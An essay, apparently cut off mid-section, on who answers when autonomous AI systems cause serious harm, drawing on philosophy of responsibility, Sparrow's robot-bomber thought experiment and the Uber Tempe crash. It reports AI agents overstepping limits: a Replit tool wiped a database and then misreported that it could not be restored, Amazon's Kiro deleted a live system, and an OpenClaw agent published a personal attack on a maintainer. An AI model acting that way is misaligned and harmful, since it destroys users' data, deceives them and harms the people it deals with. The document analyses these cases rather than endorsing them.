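# Who answers when AI systems make high-stakes decisions without human oversight

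## What accountability requires and where autonomous systems strain it

Hospitals, insurers, benefits offices and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for decisions that people used to make, and in some cases no person checks the result before it takes effect. An accountability gap exists when such a decision does serious harm and no court, regulator or other body can make anyone explain the harm, pay for it or correct it, whether or not anyone is to blame.

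In a hypothetical case, an emergency department uses a system that sorts waiting patients by urgency. At three in the morning, the system puts a woman with sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, near the bottom of the list. The nurses call patients in the listed order, as the hospital has told them to, and no doctor checks the order until seven. By then her kidneys have failed. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that put the system to use. The developer, the organisation that built the system, is a software company that licensed a model from another firm and trained it further on patient records from other hospitals.

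### Blame, liability and accountability

The question of who is responsible for the woman's injury combines several questions. One is whether anyone is morally responsible, meaning that it would be appropriate to blame them for the injury (or to praise them for a good outcome). A night manager who muted an alarm to sleep would be morally responsible. Another is who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The hospital may be liable even if everyone who works there behaved well.

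*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about European government, gives the standard definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an inspector or a medical tribunal. Bovens kept the definition narrow because he thought the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Openness alone does not meet this definition. A hospital that publishes its error rates every month is still not accountable if no particular body has to read them or can demand more.

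For the woman's family, a working relation of this kind would go through four steps:

1. Someone explains. The hospital, and behind it the developer, must tell the forum what the system did that night and why they let it run without a check.
2. Someone competent judges. A body with the time and expertise to test the explanation decides whether it is good enough.
3. A consequence follows. It may be a fine, damages or a lost licence, or only an unpleasant hour in front of the cameras.
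4. Someone corrects the fault, so that the next patient with sepsis does not land at the bottom of the list.

Bovens's account stops at the third step. He holds that a consequence must be possible, though it need not happen, because that possibility separates being held to account from handing over information. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the opening chapter of a study of democratic government, adds the fourth step, in which the actor's decision may be corrected, either on the forum's orders or because the actor comes to see the need. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield, 2026) goes further and treats learning and better future behaviour as the broader purpose of accountability, with blame as only one of its uses. That seems right for software, because an uncorrected ranking system will repeat its mistake every night in every hospital that runs it, while a tired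 doctor who misjudges one patient may well judge the next one correctly.

Accountability can fail at one step even when the others are in place. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes forums with large formal powers that are "paper tigers" because they are unwilling or unable to do the monitoring. An inquest with nobody who can read the system's logs could question the hospital at length and be no closer to a judgement. There may also be more than one forum. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) places authorities at several levels above those who do the work, and Bovens points out that different forums apply different criteria. A court would ask whether the hospital broke the law, while a medical tribunal would ask whether a doctor met the standards of the profession, and the two could reach opposite verdicts about the same events.

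For present purposes, the actor who answers for a decision has to be a person or an organisation, not the AI system itself. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) sets the test that a forum must be able to request information from an agent, discuss it and impose a sanction, and finds that today's AI fails in too many cases. Some systems can produce an answer when a user asks about their actions, but the answer may be worthless. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) recounts how a coding tool made by the company Replit wiped a database of more than 1,200 executives in 2025, then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data, which he later did by hand. Sanctioning a system is harder still. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 27 AI professionals, one of whom compared the situation to a dog bite, where the victim sues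 the owner rather than the dog.

### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an act only if they had adequate control over it and knew, in the relevant sense, what it was and what it would do. Both requirements go back to Aristotle. On one standard account in the same encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, control includes the power to have done otherwise.

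The nurse who called other patients first controlled whom she called, but she did not know the list was wrong, and she has an excuse unless she had reason to suspect it. The hospital's purchasing manager is a harder case if the developer sent him a test report showing that the system missed sepsis in younger patients and he never opened it. He was also ignorant, but most philosophers hold that ignorance is no excuse when the person is to blame for it.

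Philosophers dispute how far back this tracing can go. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that the manager is blameworthy for leaving the report unread only if he knew at the time that this was wrong. If he didn't, blame has to be traced to a still earlier lapse, and the tracing may never reach anyone who knowingly did wrong. Opponents find this far too lenient, because people who forget a child's allergy and feed her the wrong food seem blameworthy even though the danger never crossed their minds at the time. The dispute matters a great deal for AI because the important human choices are usually made months before the harm, by people who aren't thinking about any particular patient.

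**Learned behaviour** is the first thing that weakens control. No engineer wrote a rule that moved this woman down the list. The developer chose the data and the goal, and training produced the system's behaviour. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds that even the developers, who understand the method in general, do not know how the system reached its decision about a given person. An engineer interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues contrasted this with ordinary programming, where one can trace a mistake to line 300 of a file. Another interviewee wondered whether a developer is still responsible for a model that has kept learning from new data for six months after release.

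Yet developers know more than this may suggest. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, whose 2004 article gave this problem its name, described a system for diagnosing lung cancer whose builders made missed cancers very unlikely but took much less care over false alarms. They could not predict which healthy patients would be frightened by a false alarm, but they could predict that some would be. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough knowledge for blame. Some require a belief that this specific kind of harm might follow, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt. On the second view, the builders of the hospital's system could not easily plead ignorance.

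**Speed** leaves no time for a person to step in. Coeckelbergh's examples are anti-missile defences and high-frequency trading, where the demand for a reason "always comes too late". Medsker and Virmani describe a more ordinary case from December 2025, when engineers at Amazon gave Kiro, an AI agent for programming, a bug to fix. (An AI agent uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, without a person approving each one.) Kiro reportedly deleted the live system to rebuild it, and customers in mainland China lost a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error", because an engineer had broader permissions than they should have had.

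In the weeks before the deletion, someone could have narrowed the agent's permissions or extended to it the two-person approval rule that Amazon already applied to its engineers. Medsker and Virmani's objection that no human could have prevented the failure therefore holds only for the minutes in which the deletion ran. Speed moves control to an earlier point, and often to a different person. It also reduces knowledge, because whoever sets the permissions has to foresee a whole range of possible actions and never sees the one that does the damage.

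**Long supply chains** divide control and knowledge among many parties. In the hospital case, one firm trained the original model, a second adapted it, other hospitals supplied the records, and the deployer decided to run it unattended. Each controlled one part and knew little about the others. Coeckelbergh observes that software also moves between uses. The police can end up with a face recognition program built for medicine, and its makers may never have considered the people it now affects. He adds that the chain includes physical parts too. A faulty sensor can give a working program bad readings, as investigators suspected in the crash of Lion Air flight 610.

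### In, on and out of the loop

People who design automated systems distinguish three levels of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision. For example, a doctor confirms every place on the list before the nurses act on it. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can intervene. With humans out of the loop, nobody approves decisions or watches the system, as happened at the hospital between midnight and seven.

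These labels describe a formal arrangement, but control and knowledge depend on what the person can do in practice. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues from the knowledge condition that a human in the loop can be responsible for a decision only if she has an explanation of the system's recommendation. Medsker and Virmani also ask for time to evaluate the proposal and a power to refuse that the system's design enforces. A doctor who has four seconds per patient to approve recommendations, with no reasons on the screen, lacks the time and understanding to evaluate them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes her position worse. Coeckelbergh doubts that it makes sense to speak of a human on the loop when the supervisor cannot intervene in time.

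### Many hands

Blame was hard to assign in large organisations long before AI. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is responsible for the result. In the version most relevant here, each contributor did too little to deserve blame for the whole. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, cites a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not find individuals seriously enough at fault to receive a fitting penalty.

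Da Silva also discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Philip Pettit that needs only three people and can be adapted to the hospital. A committee of three will buy the ranking system if a majority agrees on each of three points: that it is accurate, that it is safe at night and that the hospital can afford it. Each member doubts a different point and accepts the other two, so every point passes by two votes to one. The hospital buys the system, although each member would have voted against the purchase as a whole. Afterwards, all three can use the voting record to show that they had doubts.

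Bovens lists four ways a forum can deal with the problem of many hands. It can treat the organisation as a single actor and skip the search for individuals. It can make the person at the top answer for everyone below. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which he thinks is rarely fair. Or it can judge each person by his or her own contribution, as medical tribunals do with doctors. He considers this last way the most morally adequate, but it requires a record of who did what, which is hard to assemble when a learned system is spread over several suppliers. Treating the organisation as a single actor avoids that difficulty within one organisation, but the hospital case involves at least three, and each can blame the others.

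Sometimes a forum cannot find anyone to hold to account. OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that anyone can run. One such agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and when a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Nguyen and colleagues report that its operator remained unidentifiable for over a week, and that OpenClaw's licence disclaimed liability for everyone in the chain of contributors. They checked the case against 20 conditions that undermine accountability, found 17 of them, and conclude that in some arrangements accountability is out of reach "regardless of effort". Their analysis draws on only three public sources, and they allow that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes. A duty to register the operator of every agent might be one such change.

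### A gap in blame and a gap in compensation

The law can hold someone liable in several ways, which differ in how much they depend on that person's conduct or state of mind. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and the hospital's unread test report would be good evidence of that failure. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. The family would still have to show that the system caused the injury, but the hospital's good record would not help the hospital. Product liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product, here most likely the developer. For most serious crimes, prosecutors must prove criminal intent, a guilty state of mind such as meaning to cause the harm, and probably nobody at the hospital or the developer had it.

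A responsibility gap occurs when someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for it. A storm that flattens a house leaves no such gap, because no one thinks anybody ought to be blamed. Philosophers disagree about whether AI creates responsibility gaps. Da Silva describes them in terms of how much blame people deserve. Several people may each deserve a little, but the total still falls short of what the harm seems to call for.

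People harmed by an AI system can be compensated even if no one is to blame. The philosopher Christian List proposes that someone should accept strict liability for the harm, as a second-best solution, when an AI system cannot itself meet the conditions for responsibility. Da Silva replies that the gap in responsibility remains if the person who pays is not genuinely responsible. That is correct, though an injured patient may care more about being able to pay for treatment. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt C$812 after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the company liable for all the information on its website. The tribunal did not have to establish which employee, if any, deserved blame.

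Conversely, if the purchasing manager had read the report, understood it and switched the system on regardless, it would be clear who was to blame, but the woman would still get nothing if the hospital was bankrupt and uninsured. Payment may also leave the other steps of accountability undone. The hospital's insurer could settle with her on condition that she keep quiet, nobody would ever explain the ranking, and the hospital would use the same software to sort patients the following night.

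## A thought experiment about a robot bomber: is anyone to blame?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would do harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone. His examples were modest, among them an office lift, a Mars rover and Sony's robot dog. The argument has five steps:

1. We can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
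2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for its normal operation and the manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that people lack.
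5. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias uses a candle to illustrate how we usually assign responsibility. If a woman burns her house down with a candle, she is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. His example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error doesn't fit this pattern. One day the lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have removed the error beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

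The third step is the vulnerable one, because the lift's manufacturer, like the builders of Matthias's cancer-diagnosis system, can foresee roughly how often errors will happen. Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and dismisses it on the grounds that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That seems too quick, since we blame someone who throws bricks off a roof even if he has no idea whom they will hit. Matthias also concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point". Much of the later debate is about whether it is different.

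Not every blameless accident leaves a troubling gap in responsibility. Matthias says that if a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled rover in a Martian sandstorm because his signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and society absorbs the loss. Perhaps we should say the same about the executive's meeting. The argument works only if the harm is so grave that attributing it to bad luck would be indecent.

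### The surrendered soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The aircraft is an autonomous weapon, which means that once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. The aircraft fully understood the situation and had reasons for the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it meant to frighten the soldiers who were watching. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

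Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that the victims' relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why the deaths happened. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thinks this is also part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

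The programmers are the obvious suspects, because the aircraft was presumably not supposed to bomb prisoners. Sparrow would blame them if they were negligent. But if they tested the aircraft carefully and warned the air force that it might attack the wrong people, the air force accepted that risk by flying it. And if the aircraft can learn, its choices may reflect its experience in the field more than its original program. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

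Sparrow reports that the armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. They treat long-range artillery the same way: the officer who orders the fire accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow grants that the comparison works for existing weapons, but argues that it fails for the aircraft in his thought experiment because the officer's orders influence what the aircraft does but do not determine it. If the aircraft really chooses its own targets, we cannot fairly hold the officer responsible for the deaths.

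This is weaker than Sparrow's argument about the programmers. He assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does, which is surely too strong. If an officer puts a soldier with a record of shooting prisoners in charge of prisoners, and the soldier shoots one, the officer shares the blame even though the soldier chose to shoot. Unlike the robot, though, the soldier can also be blamed, and probably deserves the larger share.

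Could the aircraft carry its share? Sparrow takes the idea seriously enough to consider docking the machine's wages, locking it up or destroying it. He argues that none of this would be punishment unless the machine could suffer, and suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. No weapon in existence or on the drawing board comes near that. If one ever did, we would have to grieve for it as we do for human soldiers, and the army would lose its reason for building it, which was to fight without risking soldiers' lives. (Whether the law should make an AI system a legal person is a separate question, since companies are legal persons and don't suffer.)

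Sparrow compares autonomous weapons most closely to child soldiers. A child soldier makes real decisions that his commander does not control, yet he doesn't understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons will be in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army that uses them must then wrong either the victims, by holding nobody responsible for their deaths, or an officer, by punishing her for something she did not control. He concludes that it would be unethical to use them at all.

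A rule that a person must approve every strike would avoid the problem for a time. Sparrow doubts that armies would keep the rule, because battles are getting faster and the enemy can jam the radio link. Even with the rule, a pilot might approve a target only because software has marked it as hostile.

### Three more gaps and a wish for retribution

Both arguments are about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call the lack of anyone to blame the culpability gap, and they add three others. Their account of public accountability is Bovens's relation between an actor and a forum, restricted to public agents. By moral accountability they mean something more everyday, the ability of people to explain to one another why they acted as they did. Active responsibility concerns the duty to prevent harm before it happens. All four gaps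 could occur in the bomber case:

| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise with the bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can legitimately blame | Nobody intended the attack, foresaw it or could have stopped it |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | The officer cannot tell her own colleagues why the aircraft attacked |
| Public accountability | A public body that explains its decisions to a forum | The defence ministry refers an inquiry to a contractor, which keeps the software secret |
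| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The engineers assume that surrender is the army's business and never test for it |

Learning is only one of several causes of these gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a bureaucracy using quite simple software can also produce them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) adopts the list of gaps for teams of people and robot swarms in crisis management.

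Da Silva objects to putting such different problems under one name. An army could publicly explain the bombing in full, and the families might still feel that someone owed them redress. He is right that an explanation would not settle who is to blame. But the longer list is useful for accountability because a ministry can require tests for surrender and write disclosure into its contracts without waiting for philosophers to agree about culpability.

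In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) notes that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and that many legal and moral philosophers think they are right to. As robots do more of the world's work, they will cause more of its harm. Danaher argues that robots are unlikely to meet the conditions for retributive blame, so victims will want someone punished when no one deserves it.

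After the bombing, that eagerness would most likely fall on the officer, because a court can put her in prison. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note Danaher's worry about scapegoats, and Sparrow fears the officer would become one. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies that the wish for retribution rests on deontological intuitions, roughly the sense that some acts are wrong or deserve punishment whatever the consequences. It applies a debunking argument to these intuitions, which tries to show that their causes give us no reason to think them true. Even if the argument succeeds, the soldiers' families would probably still want a trial, and the officer would still risk prison.

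### Blame for launching the aircraft

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) give the most direct denial that there is a responsibility gap. They accept that a responsible person must have helped to cause the outcome, made her own considered decision, and known, or had a duty to know, what might follow. But they deny that she must also keep control of events once she has set them in motion. For example, a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist cannot control the car at that moment. They argue that he is still responsible because he knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive.

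The officer's position is similar. She cannot predict which people the aircraft will wrongly attack, but the kinds of thing that can go wrong are limited and fairly obvious. If she did not think of them, she should have, since considering the risks is part of her job. Lauwaert and Oimann also use Sparrow's child soldier example against him. If a child with a gun kills civilians, most people would hold the officer who recruited him responsible, even though that officer did not control the child either. Anyone who would excuse the commander of the aircraft must explain why that judgment is wrong or why the aircraft is different.

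On this view, a person is to blame for launching an aircraft that they know is unpredictable. This is convincing in some versions of the case. Suppose a test report showed that the aircraft often failed to recognise a white flag, and the officer sent it over a front where enemy units were surrendering. She would plainly be to blame. If nobody had tested whether the aircraft could recognise surrender and she never asked, her ignorance would not excuse her.

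But blame for taking the risk may not be the same as blame for the deaths. Suppose two officers ignore the same report and launch identical aircraft on the same morning. One aircraft patrols an empty valley and returns, while the other finds the column. If blame depends only on what people know and choose, both officers deserve the same amount, and nobody would blame the first for a massacre. If blame also depends on results, the second officer deserves more, but only because of where the enemy happened to be. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, and it is much older than AI. Lauwaert and Oimann seem to think results count, since they say that people who take a risk accept that others may punish them if it goes badly.

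Even then, the second officer is guilty of recklessness that led to deaths, but a human pilot who bombed the column on purpose would be guilty of something worse. If a gap is a shortfall in blame, as Da Silva holds, the officer's recklessness only partly fills it.

A sceptic can reply that the shortfall is an illusion. If a reckless officer had killed the same soldiers with a stray shell, we would blame her for recklessness and not look for a murderer as well. We look for one here only because, in the story, the aircraft meant to kill them. Da Silva reports three conditions for a gap, proposed by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich: something that is at least a minimal agent must have done the act, nobody must be responsible for it, and a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The aircraft must therefore be enough of an agent to commit an atrocity but not enough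 of one to deserve blame for it. Sparrow designed his imaginary bomber to fit that description. A system that merely misclassifies a column of men fits it far less clearly, and its errors may be more like the stray shell than like murder.

### When the risk was reasonable

Now suppose the air force did everything properly. It tested the aircraft on thousands of simulated surrenders, and the aircraft recognised them more reliably than human pilots did. The officer who launched it knew it could still fail but had no safer way to carry out a necessary mission.

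Lauwaert and Oimann's argument appears to make even the careful officer a candidate for punishment, because she foresaw this kind of harm and went ahead. The argument needs a further condition about whether the risk was justified. Otherwise, every surgeon whose patient died of a known complication would be a candidate too. The driver with epilepsy seems blameworthy largely because we assume he should have taken the bus. If his doctors had told him after years without a seizure that he was fit to drive, most of us would judge him much more gently. Lauwaert and Oimann allow that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm. The careful officer's case suggests there may also be one when someone foresaw the risk and was right to take it.

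A gap of this kind may be harmless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare autonomous weapons to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and we accept that nobody is to blame. On their proposal, a society may likewise use a weapon that reduces the total risk and keeps each individual's risk as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this assumes someone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. The comparison also fits the bomber poorly, because people who drive over a bridge usually belong to the society that decided how safe it must be, while the surrendering soldiers had no say in the error rate that killed them.

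Lauwaert and Oimann offer another reason not to worry. Blame is meant to prevent further wrongs and affirm the worth of the victims, and they argue that both can be done without blame. A programmer can correct the aircraft, and a funeral can honour the dead. The correction may well work, but the funeral is less persuasive, because Sparrow's complaint was about what the killers owe the people they killed, and the dead men's own side will presumably hold the funeral.

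Danaher has since argued that responsibility gaps are sometimes desirable. According to the summary of his view in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they can relieve people of the burden of tragic moral choices. That may comfort a doctor who has one ventilator and two dying patients, but it doesn't apply to the bomber, whose choice wasn't tragic because it had a good option and didn't take it.

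Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues by contrast that too many people are responsible rather than too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver deserves no blame, but we would be appalled if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can say little more than that he did his best and failed. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm they had a duty to guard against, however careful they were and however small their part.

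By that standard, the careful officer is answerable for the bombing, and so are the programmers, the testers and the officials who approved the aircraft. Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, because there are too many people for anyone to call them all to account, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. But he allows that those with greater responsibility may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. This partly resolves the dilemma, since an inquiry might reasonably begin with the officer and the chief programmer.

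The officer can tell the families why she launched the aircraft and what precautions she took, but not why it bombed men who were surrendering, which is half of what Sparrow thought they should know. If the aircraft's logs are unreadable, there may be nobody who can explain the bombing, even if many people apologise for it.

Kiener's theory also excuses some people who ought to face questions. Suppose a second engineer had designed a backup system that would have bombed the column if the main system had not. On his view, she is not answerable for the deaths because her system never acted. But an inquiry into how to prevent another bombing would need her testimony as much as anyone's.

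Critics may say that they wanted someone to blame, and that answerability is no substitute. Kiener replies that once people have a fair way of demanding answers, it is unclear what blame would add, though blame remains appropriate if the answers reveal a fault. This reply is more plausible for the lorry driver, whom the parents can meet, than for an officer on the other side of a war. Her government has little reason to send her to face the families, and without a forum that can make her attend, she may never fulfil her duty to answer.

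The philosopher Trystan Goetze reaches a similar conclusion by starting with the people who build the systems. In 2022 he argued that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for what their systems do even when they are not to blame for it. He calls this connection moral entanglement, and their position resembles that of a mother who apologises and pays when her small son breaks a neighbour's window. Sparrow compared the programmers to parents whose grown children have left home. The bomber's programmers seem to fall between the two, particularly if they still send it software updates. Goetze would have them acknowledge the bombing as theirs to deal with and help to put things right. Refusing would be a new wrong, and we could blame them for it without pretending that they had chosen to kill anyone.

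Kiener has defended a version of the view that people can become responsible for something by accepting responsibility for it. He calls the objection that responsibility cannot come "out of the blue" the strongest one against this view. He answers that the programmers were answerable all along. By stepping forward, they give others permission to hold them to account, so it is no longer arbitrary to single them out.

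*The Start Button Problem* (2025), which looks for a basis for human responsibility in a difference between human and AI behaviour, finds no consensus on any solution to the moral problem. The replies above all assume that identifiable people are behind the machine. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI agent's owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. If the bomber were still on patrol after the army that launched it had dissolved, the families might never find out whom to ask.

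## Self-driving cars: the safety driver, the manufacturer and the jury

In the bomber case, philosophers could stipulate that everyone had been careful. When a self-driving test car first hit and killed a pedestrian, several people and organisations had been careless, and the authorities had to decide which of them would answer for the death.

### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. She was a human on the loop, meaning that the software did all the driving while she watched the road, ready to take over if it failed.

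The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The logs show how the software classified her from then on:

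| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
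| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software registers an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

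Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded its record of where the object had been. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had reason to expect such people. Its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included dummies that stepped into the road.

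Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, but it did not alert her when the delay began. If the software could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit when the delay ended, it would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

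The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. With its system on, the car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but the system might have saved her life even if it had performed much worse.

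Vasquez was looking down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. She looked at the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and records from her phone account show that the phone was streaming a television programme throughout the drive. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash.

Uber had made it harder for its safety drivers to stay attentive and had rarely checked whether they did. In the autumn of 2017, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Vasquez had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the software driving. A camera pointed at her face, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her footage before the crash. The company knew that some of its drivers used their phones, because in less than a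 year it had caught 18 of them, retrained nine and dismissed nine.

### One prosecution

Prosecutors in Maricopa County passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because they had previously worked with Uber. Yavapai's county attorney replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, and returned the case to Maricopa County.

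Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*, her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone beside her. They also argued that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

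Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. The family therefore had someone to claim against, but no court publicly examined whether Uber's design was negligent. The NTSB investigated the crash and found that the company's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to it. However, the NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Polk could have prosecuted Uber but declined to.

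The correction went much better. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It had also put a second person back in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash with updated software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and Herzberg survived. If accountability is mainly about preventing the next death, the response was at least partly a success. But the original design is harder to excuse because Uber needed only nine months to change it.

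### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, offers one explanation for why blame in such cases settles on one person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish stresses that this can happen without the company intending it, through how the system divides control and how newspapers report the failure.

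Her main example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979 a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the water around the core, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout.

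Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The press blamed the machine. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong had been patients saying it hurt. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a dramatic accident, before anyone has studied the software. Within days of the crash in Tempe, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and left open the possibility of charges against the driver.

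Elish wrote before prosecutors charged Vasquez. The case has since become the standard illustration of Elish's idea, but it fits less well than Three Mile Island does. The plant's operators were working hard with misleading gauges. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a working brake pedal, and if the phone records have been read correctly, she was breaking a rule she knew about. On the previous section's account of blame, she took a foreseeable risk with someone else's life without good reason.

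She had no say in the software's treatment of jaywalkers, the disabled brakes or the empty seat beside her, which together turned an ordinary lapse into a death. The lapse was also predictable. The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the habit of relaxing when a machine has worked well many times. But it still named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, alongside Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight. Green, who criticises the report on his own website, finds this conclusion inexplicable given the NTSB's own account of how 72 uneventful laps reduce anyone's vigilance.

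Vasquez seems to have deserved some of the blame, but far less than she got. A criminal prosecutor has few ways to divide blame between a driver and a company. The prosecutor can charge either, both or neither, and each charge is decided separately. A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault.

### A jury divides the fault

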